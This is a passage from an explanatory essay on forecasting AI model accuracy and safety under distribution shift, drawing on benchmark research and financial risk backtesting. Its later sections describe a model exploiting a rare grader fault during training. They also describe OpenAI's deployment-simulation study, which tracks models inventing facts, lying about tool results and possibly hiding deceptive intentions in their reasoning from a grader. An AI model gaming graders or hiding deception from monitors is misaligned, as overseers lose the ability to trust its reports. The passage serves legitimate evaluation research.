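| A and B | 84% | 69% |
| A and C | 90% | 78% |
| B and C | 93% | 84% |

After the probit transform, the best line through these three points has a slope of about 1 and an intercept of about −0.5. If network A was right on 88% of old complaints, its predicted accuracy on the new ones is about 75%. This prediction requires no labeled complaints from the new country. Baek and colleagues' main version refines it by also using each network's own agreements with the others.

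The average error of that version was between 0.3 and 2.1 percentage points on seven of the eight datasets where the accuracies fell on a line. On the eighth, CIFAR-10.2, it was 3.9 points, although the paper's text gives the error as no more than two points on such datasets. The agreements on CIFAR-10.2 followed a higher line than the accuracies did. For a model with 95% accuracy before the shift, that higher line would give about 88% after it instead of 84%.

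A weak correlation between agreements before and after the shift is a reason to distrust the estimate, and an evaluator can check for it without correct answers. On Camelyon17, the R² between values before and after the shift was only 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. On the wildlife photographs, the two figures were 0.74 and 0.42. The method's average error on these two datasets was about five points. Other methods that use only unmarked data mostly did worse, with errors of up to 13.6 points, although averaging each model's stated confidence did slightly better on the wildlife photographs.

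The method doesn't require many separately trained models. Saved copies from different stages of one network's training were enough to estimate accuracy to within 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. But the agreement and accuracy lines seem to match only for neural networks. For random forests and other classical methods, the two lines had different slopes.

The method still needs inputs from after the shift. In spring, the company has no complaints from a country where it has no customers, so it can't calculate how often its networks agree on them. In backtesting terms, the forecast origin must come after the shift. An evaluator can estimate accuracy within days of the shift, without waiting for marked answers, but can't do so before it happens.

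### Wrong labels can reverse the correlation

Higher accuracy before a shift can also be correlated with lower accuracy after it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed how this can happen when training data contain wrong labels and many nuisance features, which are inputs with no bearing on the answer.

Suppose a linear model decides whether a complaint is about delivery. One input, the signal, is +1 for delivery complaints and −1 for all others. The model also receives hundreds of irrelevant measurements, such as the hour the customer wrote, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the labels are correct, the model needs only the signal. But if someone has labelled a delivery complaint as a billing complaint, the signal does not match the label for that case. A model trained until it matches every training label must then use irrelevant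 measurements to match that one.

More data helps the model learn the signal, but it also contains more wrong labels to memorise. In this invented example, the model classifies a complaint as "delivery" if the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. Half of all complaints are about delivery, and the shift lowers every irrelevant measurement by 0.3.

| | Trained on less data | Trained on more data |
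|---|---|---|
| Weight on the signal | 4 | 20 |
| Irrelevant measurements used, each with weight 1 | 16 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of their total | 4 | 10 |
| Accuracy before the shift | 84% | 98% |
| Change in their total after the shift | −4.8 | −30 |
| Accuracy on delivery complaints after the shift | 42% | 16% |
| Accuracy on other complaints after the shift | 99% | about 100% |
| Overall accuracy after the shift | 70% | 58% |

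Before the shift, the irrelevant measurements partly cancel out, so a hundred of them produce a typical error of 10. The shift moves them all in the same direction, so its effects add up to 30. The model that was more accurate before the shift can lose more accuracy after it.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a general result for linear models in which the shift leaves the signal alone. It has three conditions:

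- The model gives appreciable weight to nuisance features.
- On average, the shift moves those features in a direction that counts against the model's current answer.
- The model's totals are close enough to zero for this movement to change the answer.

The probability of an error on such a case is then at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ increases with the number of nuisance features the model uses.

This result differs from Miller and colleagues' theory in its condition about direction. In their theory, the shift is almost perpendicular to anything the model uses. Sanyal and colleagues argue that an exactly perpendicular shift is very unlikely and that a slight alignment is enough. But their simulation suggests that the degree of alignment matters. The correlation was negative when the angle between the shift and the harmful direction was below 45°, and became more positive as the angle widened.

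Another simulation used one signal, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels. More training data raised accuracy before the shift but lowered it afterwards. When the labels were correct, more data raised both.

The researchers also trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had tied the type of object to the region and made half of the labels wrong. Among networks that had memorised every training label, accuracy before the shift correlated negatively with accuracy after it. The correlation was positive when the labels were correct, and positive but weaker for networks trained on the wrong labels that had not memorised them all, for instance because training stopped early. Half is an extreme share of wrong labels, and in a separate test on coloured digits the correlation turned negative only at the higher noise levels. A negative correlation is therefore most likely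 among models that perfectly fit data with many wrong labels.

### Shortcuts bend the line

A spurious feature helps predict the answer in the training data without being a reason for it. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a model trained on photos of cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to label any animal on grass as a cow.

In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied how such shortcuts affect the linear relationship between accuracy before and after a shift. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets, three with a spurious feature and three with a rare group but no spurious feature. In the standard design of one dataset, 90% of the training images show indoor cats or outdoor dogs, and 10% show outdoor cats or indoor dogs. The post-shift test contains equal numbers from the majority and minority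 groups.

With a spurious feature, the points formed a curve. The invented models below show how that can happen.

| | Majority group | Minority group | Before the shift (90:10) | After the shift (50:50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 70% | 60% | 69% | 65% |
| Middling model | 90% | 40% | 85% | 65% |
| Strong model | 98% | 70% | 95% | 84% |

The middling model has learned to use the background, which raises its accuracy on the majority but lowers it on the minority. It is 16 points more accurate than the weak model before the shift and no more accurate after it. The strong model has also learned to recognise the animals. An evaluator who drew a probit line through the weak and strong models would forecast 75% accuracy for the middling model after the shift, which is ten points too high.

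In the real data, the probit transform straightened the relationship for the three datasets without a spurious feature but not for the three with one. Liang and colleagues then varied the strength of a spurious feature while keeping the number of training images and the sizes of the two groups constant. The relationship curved more as the feature got stronger, which is good evidence that the feature causes the curve. Models trained with three methods designed to cope with distribution shift also followed the curve.

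Shortcuts also make Baek and colleagues' method too optimistic. If two networks call every indoor animal a cat, they agree on every indoor dog and are both wrong. Liang and colleagues found that agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly without a spurious feature but was too high with one. The agreements also formed a curve, so an evaluator might notice the problem by plotting them. They could miss it if they checked only R², which can still be high when the curve is gentle.

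### Pooled scores can hide a reversal

Even when accuracy after a shift rises in a straight line with accuracy before it, the models that were better before the shift can do worse on some group of cases. Suppose two models have 80% and 90% accuracy before a shift. After it, the first model's accuracy is 60% on two fifths of the cases and 60% on the rest, while the second's is 50% and 85%. Overall accuracy after the shift is then 60% for the first model and 71% for the second. An evaluator who sees only these totals will conclude that the second model handles the shift better, although it is the worse choice for the customers behind two fifths of the cases.

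*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such groups within a test set. In widely used benchmarks where models' overall accuracies before and after the shift fall along a line, the method found subsets in which higher accuracy before the shift predicted lower accuracy after it. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the post-shift test cases.

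A search for reversals will find some by chance, just as testing enough trading strategies will turn up one that appears to work. Salaudeen and colleagues report that the cases in their subsets have related content, which chance alone would be unlikely to produce. The search also requires knowing which post-shift answers were correct, so it can explain a failure but not predict it. Before a shift, an evaluator can report separate scores only for groups that someone has already defined.

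### A fact about models or about benchmarks?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with methods designed to handle new kinds of data, using seven collections of datasets. Ordinary training, when implemented carefully, did as well as the best of these methods. Together with the line, this suggested that shortcuts rarely do much harm in practice and that the way to improve accuracy after a shift is to improve it before the shift. Alternatively, the benchmarks may have contained few shifts in which relying on a shortcut would lower accuracy.

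Mania and Sra offered an early explanation of the line. They argued that it appears when models are similar, in the sense that a stronger one gets right nearly everything a weaker one does, and when the shift is mild, with each case about as likely to occur after it as before.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers had also tested too narrow a selection of models. A large earlier study had found some datasets without a line but none with a downward slope. Teney and colleagues returned to Camelyon17, one of the datasets where the line had failed. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each from ten random starting points, saving a copy after each of ten passes through the data, for a total of 1,000 models. They trained another 24,000 with a method that pushes models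 to rely on different features.

Within nearly every network, the copies with higher accuracy before the shift had lower accuracy after it. This downward slope was slight among the ordinarily trained models, whose pre-shift accuracies were very close together, but obvious among the more varied ones. The slope disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models that had made all ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. These models formed a vertical strip, with similar accuracy before the shift and very different accuracy after it, as in the earlier study.

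Choosing models by their pre-shift score can hide the pattern in the same way. Teney and colleagues criticise a benchmark whose developers tuned every method for pre-shift accuracy and then reported no correlation between accuracy before and after the shift. All the methods scored 98–99% before the shift, which left almost no variation to correlate with accuracy after it.

Teney and colleagues also tested five other datasets using only standard training methods, and found downward slopes to varying extents in four. One of the four tests models on arXiv papers from a later period than the training papers, so gradual change over time doesn't guarantee a positive correlation. Still, the clearest result on Camelyon17 came from deliberately varied last layers, which few developers would use. The results show that a positive correlation can't be taken for granted, but the researchers say they can't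 estimate how common a negative one is.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most leading benchmarks can't measure the robustness they are supposed to measure. They derive conditions under which a test can reveal whether a model relies on a spurious feature. Under these conditions, accuracy before the shift should not have a strong positive correlation with accuracy after it, but on most leading benchmarks it does.

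*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) gives an example of a suitable shift, using coloured digits. Colour helps to predict the answer in two sets of digits, and the relationship is reversed in a third. Standard methods remained accurate on the first two sets but did poorly on the third. The gap between the worst result and the typical one was still large when the researchers added another set with the usual relationship, but became much smaller when they added a set with the reversed one.

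Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues start from conditions on the shift, so their argument about misspecified benchmarks isn't circular. It would be if the only sign of a good benchmark were the absence of a line relating accuracy before and after the shift. But their result doesn't show how often real shifts meet their conditions. An evaluator whose shifts resemble the move from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 can still rely on the line, even if CIFAR-10.2 is a poor test of whether models use shortcuts.

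The later studies undermine the general advice to concentrate on pre-shift accuracy, which some researchers drew from the lines that Miller and colleagues measured, but they don't overturn the measurements. The best-supported explanation for the lines is that the models were similar and the shifts left most of their shortcuts intact. A forecaster who relies on such a line before a new kind of shift assumes that this shift will also leave most shortcuts intact, which neither pre-shift scores nor a high R² on other shifts can confirm.

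There is less evidence from language models, and it is older. Teney and colleagues cite published results on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Training data for this task are known to contain shortcuts, and on three benchmarks with severe shifts, the models that did better before the shift did worse after it. For question answering, where the shifts were milder, the correlation was positive. In another study they cite, copies of BERT (an early language model) trained from different random starting points had similar scores on the standard test but varied widely on one designed to expose shortcuts.

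None of these studies tested a current large language model, for which even accuracy "before the shift" is hard to define. When Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 photographs without training them on CIFAR-10, the results did not fall on the usual line, because neither test set came from the models' training distribution. A large language model has trained on so much text that an outside evaluator often can't tell which of two benchmarks is closer to its training data. An evaluator can still plot many language models' scores on one benchmark against their scores on another and fit a line. Backtesting by release date can test whether that line holds for the next model, but the result would apply only to that pair of benchmarks.

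## Why correlations change under stress

The lines in the previous section give good forecasts only while the relationship behind them lasts. Investors also rely on such relationships when they spread their money over assets that have not usually fallen together. Finance researchers were the first to measure how these relationships change in a crisis.

Suppose an investor puts half her money into each of two assets. Their returns have the same standard deviation, σ, and a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the whole portfolio is

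σ√((1 + ρ)/2).

If σ is 10% and the assets are uncorrelated, the portfolio's standard deviation is 7.1%. If ρ rises to 0.8, the standard deviation rises to 9.5%, which is 34% higher, although neither asset has become riskier on its own. In a crisis, σ usually rises as well. If σ also doubles to 20%, the portfolio's standard deviation is 19%, about 2.7 times the original 7.1%.

In 1999 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said that estimates of how assets move together during a panic are inaccurate if they are based on periods without one. Frightened investors stop distinguishing between degrees of risk, sell private assets of all kinds and buy government bonds. Kim and Finger quote him in a 2000 paper from MSCI, a financial data company, on stress tests.

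Government bonds have since become less effective at protecting investors when share prices fall. Adrian, Kramer and Malik (2026) report in *Stock-Bond Diversification Offers Less Protection From Market Selloffs*, an article for the International Monetary Fund, that bonds tended to offset losses on shares from 2000 to 2019. Since about the end of 2019, the two have tended to fall together in sharp selloffs in the United States and, to varying degrees, in Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. The article attributes the change to inflation, supply shocks and governments issuing more debt. Some funds had borrowed money on the assumption that bonds would keep offsetting losses on shares, and may have to sell quickly when both fall.

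If the correlation between shares and bonds changes from −0.4 to 0.4, the standard deviation of a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds rises from 8.9% to 10.8%, using invented standard deviations of 16% for shares and 6% for bonds. An analyst in 2019 could estimate that correlation from twenty years of daily prices, but nearly all of them came from the same regime. Adrian and colleagues want regulators to include a breakdown in correlations in their stress tests, because models that rely on historical correlations may underestimate new risks.

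### How banks backtest their risk estimates

A bank's 99% one-day value-at-risk is the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. The backtest counts the days with larger losses, which are called exceptions. An accurate model averages 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, or about a year.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international rules on bank capital, sorts the count into three zones. A higher count raises the multiplier that helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. The last three columns below show how often a model would fall in each zone, using the probabilities in the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

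| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | True rate 1% (accurate) | True rate 2% | True rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate still lands in the green zone 44% of the time. Lowering the green zone's limit would catch more bad models but also reject more good ones. The Basel Committee chose three zones because no single limit kept both errors low.

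Kupiec's test, from 1995, asks whether the exception rate differs from the claimed rate by more than chance would explain. For x exceptions in n days and a claimed rate of p, it calculates

LR = 2[x ln(x/(np)) + (n − x) ln((n − x)/(n(1 − p)))].

LR is zero when the observed rate equals the claimed rate and grows as they move apart. If the claim is true and n is large, LR exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. With 250 days and a claimed rate of 1%, six exceptions give an LR of 3.6, which passes, and seven give 5.5, which fails.

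Neither the zones nor Kupiec's test accounts for when the exceptions happen. Suppose a bank has 25 exceptions in 2,500 days, all of them in a crisis in the tenth year. The rate is exactly 1%, so LR is zero, even though the model was in the green zone for nine years and then far into the red zone. Before the crisis, an analyst might have seen no exceptions in 2,250 days, when about 22 were expected, and naturally concluded that the model was too cautious.

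Christoffersen's 1998 test checks for this kind of clustering by comparing the chance of an exception after an ordinary day with the chance after another exception. If the 25 exceptions fall on consecutive days, those chances are 1 in 2,474 and 24 in 25, and the test statistic is about 254, well above the same threshold of 3.84. But if they fall on alternate days within one ten-week crisis, no exception directly follows another, so the statistic is only 0.5 and the model passes. Tests that include lags longer than one day would detect this pattern.

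The Basel rules set a bank's zone only by its number of exceptions, but they also require the bank to explain every exception, so a supervisor who reads the explanations may notice a cluster. A count can also hide clustering from an evaluator who forecasts model scores. Even if 95% of monthly forecasts fell within their stated ranges, the misses could all have come in the three months after a major change, when the forecasts mattered most.

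### A correlation can rise while the relationship stays the same

A higher correlation in a crisis doesn't always mean that the assets have become more closely linked. Suppose y = βx + e, where x is the return on one market, y is the return on another and e is noise unrelated to x. Then

ρ² = β²σx² / (β²σx² + σe²),

where σx and σe are the standard deviations of x and the noise. Even if β and σe stay fixed, ρ rises with the spread of x. With β = 1 and σe = 2, the correlation is 0.71 when σx is 2 and 0.98 when σx is 10. In both cases y is typically about two points away from x. The wilder market has simply made the noise look small by comparison.

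Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, derived a correction. If δ is the proportional increase in the variance of x and ρ* is the correlation measured during the turmoil, the correlation at the original variance would be

ρ = ρ* / √(1 + δ(1 − ρ*²)).

In the example the variance rises from 4 to 100, so δ is 24, and the correction turns 0.98 back into 0.71.

Forbes and Rigobon applied their correction to the crash of Hong Kong's stock market in October 1997. Economists call it contagion when markets become more closely linked after a shock, and they usually tested for it by checking whether correlations had risen significantly. Forbes and Rigobon compared the month after the crash began with the full period from January 1996. Fifteen of 27 other markets showed contagion before the correction, but only Italy did after it. The Netherlands' correlation with Hong Kong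 appeared to jump from 0.35 to 0.74, but the corrected figure for the month after the crash began was 0.40. They also found almost no contagion after the Mexican crisis of 1994 or the US crash of 1987.

Their title claims more than the test can support. The corrected correlations still averaged 0.32 in the turmoil, up from 0.22 in the calm period. One month is also very little data, and the Dutch figure of 0.40 had a standard error of 0.25, so the test could easily have missed a real but moderate increase.

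The correction also assumes that Hong Kong affects the other market but not the reverse, and that no outside shock moves both. Rigobon's later review, *Contagion, spillover and interdependence* (2016), treats reverse effects and common shocks as sources of bias that vary over time as volatility changes. Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia applied a more general test to the same Hong Kong crash in *Some Contagion, Some Interdependence*. They found contagion in 5 of 17 countries under plausible assumptions about how much of Hong Kong's movement was specific to that market.

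#### Large falls and large rises

Longin and Solnik (2000), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, give a similar warning about volatile periods. They simulated two markets with normally distributed returns and a constant correlation of 0.50, then split the data in half by the size of the first market's returns. The correlation was 0.21 in the half with small returns and 0.62 in the half with large ones, even though the underlying correlation was the same throughout.

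Longin and Solnik then looked for a change in correlation that this effect could not explain. If returns are normally distributed with a constant correlation, the correlation among extreme returns in one direction should fall towards zero as the returns become more extreme, and should be the same for rises and falls. They compared this prediction with monthly returns in the United States and the United Kingdom from 1959 to 1996.

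| Distance from the average return | Correlation among falls | Correlation among rises | Expected for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0 points | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| More than 5 points | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| More than 10 points | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Large rises were correlated roughly as expected, but large falls were much more correlated. The US market's correlations with France, Germany and Japan followed the same pattern, though the difference between falls and rises was not statistically significant for Japan. Few months were this extreme, but the result did not depend on October 1987 alone, since the UK market had 19 months in the sample with returns below −10%.

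This is good evidence that correlations really do change in falling markets. Higher volatility cannot explain the change, because it would affect rising and falling markets alike. The two papers are compatible, since much of the increase in correlation during a crisis can come from the wider spread of returns even if falling markets are also more closely linked.

An analyst can look for a real change by comparing β and the size of the noise across periods, as well as ρ. Picking out the most volatile days afterwards and calculating the correlation on those is risky because the spread of x then affects the result again. Kim and Finger instead assume that each day's returns come from either a "quiet" distribution or a "hectic" one, each with its own volatility and correlation. They estimate the probability that each day was hectic, test whether the two correlations differ, and use the hectic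 correlation to predict losses in a stress test.

### What this means for benchmark correlations

The same formula applies when an evaluator measures how well scores on one AI benchmark predict scores on another. Suppose every model's score on benchmark B is its score on benchmark A plus noise with a standard deviation of two points.

| Models compared | Standard deviation of scores on A | Correlation between A and B |
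|---|---|---|
| All models, old and new | 10 points | 0.98 |
| Recent models | 2 points | 0.71 |
| The leading few | 1 point | 0.45 |

With a correlation of 0.98, B is redundant for telling a very weak model from a very strong one. If two models are 20 points apart on A, the one ahead on A will almost certainly lead on B too. But a company choosing a model usually compares strong candidates, and if two of them are two points apart on A, their order on B is reversed 24% of the time.

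An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake, reading a lower correlation as a change in the benchmarks when it comes only from a narrower range of models. Suppose the evaluator repeats the calculation next year on recent models only and gets 0.71. The narrower range explains the whole drop, so the result isn't evidence that the two benchmarks have begun to measure different things, for example because developers have trained for one of them. The variance among all models is 25 times the variance among recent ones, so δ in Forbes and Rigobon's correction is again 24, and the correction lowers 0.98 to 0.71.

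If the new correlation were 0.3, the slope or the noise might have changed, but correlations vary a lot in small samples. With ten models and a true correlation of 0.71, the measured value can easily fall anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.92. The typical error in predicting B from A is more useful because it is in points and doesn't depend on how much the models differ from one another.

The evaluator should also pick the recent or leading models without looking at B. If the evaluator picks models with a high combined score on A and B, a model that is weak on A gets in only if it is strong on B. This lowers the correlation and can make it negative.

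### When two checks miss the same defects

Correlation also matters when developers rely on several checks to catch what any single one might miss. Suppose a company uses two automatic checks on its model's replies, and each misses 10% of defects. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 1% of defects. In general, if each misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

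p² + ρp(1 − p).

At a correlation of 0.6, this is 6.4%, more than six times the figure for independent checks.

Such a correlation can arise even if neither check influences the other. Suppose one defect in ten is unusual. Each check misses 80% of the unusual defects and 2.2% of the ordinary ones, and within each group the misses are independent. Each check then misses about 10% of all defects, and both checks miss the same 6.4% or so. They fail together because the same cases are hard for both, which is likely if they share training data or an underlying model. Similarly, in Liang and colleagues' study, image classifiers that relied on the same shortcut agreed on wrong answers.

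Now suppose conditions change and half of all defects are of the unusual kind.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of defects that are unusual | 10% | 50% |
| Each check misses | 10% | 41% |
| Both checks miss | 6.4% | 32% |
| Correlation between their misses | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The share that both checks miss is five times as high as before, although each check performs as well as before on each kind of defect. The correlation has barely moved, so monitoring it would give almost no warning. This is the reverse of the market example, where the correlation rose and the underlying relationship stayed the same.

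An evaluator can directly measure how often two checks miss the same defect by planting known defects. Among 200 planted defects in the original mix, each check would miss about 20. Both would miss about 13 of the same defects, compared with about two if the checks were independent, a difference large enough to notice in a single test. The result holds only for the mix of defects planted, so the unusual kind needs its own score. Adding a third check with the same weakness would help little. It would also miss 80% of the unusual defects, so after the shift about 26% of all defects would get past all three checks.

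### What happens when someone optimises a proxy

A correlation can also weaken because people act on it. Suppose an automatic grader's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 10 and 5 points. The correlation between score and quality is 0.89. A developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Its expected score is about 28 points above average, with about 22 points from quality and 6 from error. Selecting by score still helped, but the score overstates the selected answer's quality. An overfitted backtest overstates a trading strategy's return for the same reason.

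The problem is worse if the grader has a rare fault. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that adds 100 points to its score without improving it. If the developer picks the highest-scoring of ten answers, the chance that such an answer is among them is 1%. With 1,000 answers it is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. An evaluator who checked the grader on a few hundred ordinary answers might find that its scores correlate very well with quality and never see the fault. Training a model on the grader's scores is a much more intensive search than picking from ten answers, and once the model produces the phrase, training can make it common. The errors in the scores then have a different distribution from the one the evaluator sampled.

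Selection also narrows the range of quality among the selected answers, so the correlation between quality and score falls for the same reason as in the benchmark example. This part of the fall is harmless. To distinguish it from a fault in the grader, the evaluator needs independent judgements of the highest-scoring answers, because those are the ones the developer will use.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) provides a recent measured example of choosing by a proxy. It tests machine-learning models that rank up to 100 AI-exposed US stocks by expected return. The scores below are correlations between the predicted and actual rankings.

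| Period forecast | Median score during development | Median score in the final 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trading days | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| 60 trading days | 0.167 | −0.044 |
| 90 trading days | 0.206 | −0.052 |

A developer who chose the forecast period with the highest development score would have got the lowest final score. There were only three options, and the market changed between development and final testing, so the reversal can't be attributed to selection alone. Longer forecast periods also provide fewer independent outcomes. Even Sanderink's main model, which used a 20-day period, fell short of the minimum score of 0.04 that Sanderink had set in advance.

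### Two attempts to allow for a change of regime

If relationships differ between calm and crisis, a forecast could try to include the chance that a crisis will arrive. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, works this out for a world that switches between two regimes. If the share of crisis cases is π in training and q later, and the model's error rate is R₀ in calm and R₁ in crisis, its error rate changes by

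(q − π)(R₁ − R₀).

Suppose 10% of the training days were crisis days, and the model is wrong on 40% of calm days and 60% of crisis days. If half of the later days are crisis days, its error rate rises from 42% to 50%. The error rate would not change if the mix of days stayed the same or if the model did equally well on calm and crisis days.

Poudel turns this into an upper limit on later error by adding a penalty. The penalty is the change in the crisis share times a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two regimes apart. Poudel also proves that part of this penalty is unavoidable if the training data contain no crisis. Two kinds of crisis could follow from the same calm data, and more calm data would not help determine which one to prepare for.

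Poudel tested the penalty on ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025, using models that predicted whether the next day's price would rise or fall. He trained each model on eight years of data and tested it on the following two. When Poudel calculated the penalty with the actual share of crisis days in the test period, its rank correlation with the size of the change in error was 0.729. When he used only training data, it was 0.084, which is not significantly different from zero.

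The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The penalty and the change in error are both products of the same change in the crisis share and another factor, and in the penalty that other factor hardly varied, so a fairly high correlation was built in. Poudel also calculated the change in error from the model's calm and crisis error rates in the test period, not by comparing errors measured before and after deployment.

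The second figure also doesn't rule out forecasting the crisis share, because it tests only one poor forecast. For the version that used only training data, Poudel replaced the future share, a two-year average, with the estimated chance that a calm day is followed by a crisis day. If the chance of entering a crisis is 1% a day and the chance of leaving one is 3%, a quarter of all days will be crisis days in the long run, but Poudel's forecast would be 1%. Using the long-run share instead would usually predict about the same mix as in the training data, and so no change in error. Poudel presents the method as a way to diagnose failures afterwards and leaves forecasting the mix as an open problem.

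#### Why uncertainty scores can miss the change

Another approach is to detect a new regime soon after it arrives. Many models come with an estimate of how likely each prediction is to be wrong, and it is tempting to average these and treat a rise as a warning. Sanderink proves a limit on this method. Any detector that uses only scores calculated from the model's inputs has a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy in the two regimes) of at most

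(1 + δ)/2.

Here δ measures how much the distribution of inputs differs between the regimes, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If δ is 0.2, the detector can be right at most 60% of the time. If only the correct answers have changed, δ is 0 and the detector can do no better than guessing.

Suppose a company uses a model to sort customer complaints, and it decides that damaged parcels now belong under "refunds" instead of "delivery". Customers write the same complaints as before, so the model gives the same answers with the same confidence, but many of those answers are now wrong. The model's confidence can't be used to detect this drop in accuracy, and neither can the agreement between networks that Baek and colleagues used to estimate accuracy without correct answers.

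Sanderink tested the idea on images and stocks, scoring each detector by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average of error estimates over 10,000 images detected distorted images well, with an AUC of 0.955. When only the labels changed, the AUC was exactly 0.5. The same kind of average detected the stock-ranking model's bad days with an AUC of only about 0.55, although the estimates for individual stocks helped show which rankings were likely to be wrong.

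Correlation between the stocks' scores makes this worse. The variance of an average of N scores, each with variance σ² and with an average correlation of r between pairs, is

σ²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)r].

Averaging 100 uncorrelated scores reduces the standard deviation by 90%. If the correlation between each pair of scores is 0.6, the reduction is only 22%, and averaging more scores barely increases it.

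Sanderink instead tracked the rankings' recent accuracy. This detected bad days with an AUC of 0.721 over the whole period and 0.750 in the final 14 months. A rule based on the VIX, an index of expected US stock-market volatility, scored 0.449 and 0.504 for the same periods. The ranking model had failed in 2021 and 2024 without any unusual volatility. These results come from historical simulations of one group of stocks, and the final 14 months provide only about 14 independent observations.

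Tracking outcomes is slow because the result of a 20-day forecast isn't known for 20 trading days. A faster version that used partial returns flagged a defined set of breaks a median of 25 trading days earlier. Better detection still didn't improve trading overall. A strategy that stopped trading when recent accuracy was low reduced the largest loss in a crisis only from 7.4% to 6.7%. Its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 1.88 over the whole period, compared with 2.73 for trading throughout. The strategy stayed out of the market on 47% of days, and about one in five of those would have been good days to trade.

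## Forecasting a new model's misbehaviour before release

A chatbot's new model may mislead users or break rules more or less often than the one it replaces, and developers can't tell which from the old model's record. They mostly test a new model on difficult prompts, which they write themselves or pick because earlier models went wrong on them. These tests show what a user could push the model into doing, but they are a poor guide to how often it will misbehave, because such prompts are a tiny share of ordinary use.

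OpenAI has tried to forecast a new model's rates of misbehaviour with a method it calls deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took people's real conversations with an older ChatGPT model and had the new model write the next reply.

### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps.

1. Sample users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
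2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and freeze the graders, which are models with fixed instructions for recognising each kind. The share of replies that the graders flag is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

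For example, a user might have asked the old model for five sources for an essay, received three and asked for the other two. The new model answers that last request. If the graders find invented facts in 40 of 100,000 such replies, that rate is the forecast. The method simulates only one reply, so it doesn't capture how the user would have reacted. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

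The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with the "Thinking" version of GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, the coding agent Codex and other companies' software built on the models. The main results therefore apply to ordinary use of ChatGPT.

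Eleven of the 20 tracked categories cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine include inventing facts, lying about tool results and claiming to be working in the background.

GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies both before and after release, which makes the forecast and the outcome comparable but means the backtest can't reveal some of the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all invented facts in both sets of replies, both measured rates will be half the true rates, and the forecast can still look accurate. For many categories the grader also reads the model's reasoning, so it could miss deception by a model that learned to hide its intentions there.

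### What the researchers fixed in advance

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. The conversations used for scoring date from 12 to 26 March, before the new forecasts, but the researchers report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The April forecasts are therefore blinded, but were made after the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

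The researchers had registered a claim that deployment simulation would beat persistence, the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. They had registered the same claim about Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI evaluation made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. To turn Challenging Prompts scores into rates, they fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. They could do this for only nine categories of disallowed content.

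After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two errors in their work, both of which had favoured deployment simulation. One had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been. The other was a typo that gave GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

The table shows the number of categories in which deployment simulation scored better than each baseline. The p-value is the probability of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if neither method were really better.

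| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Against persistence | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
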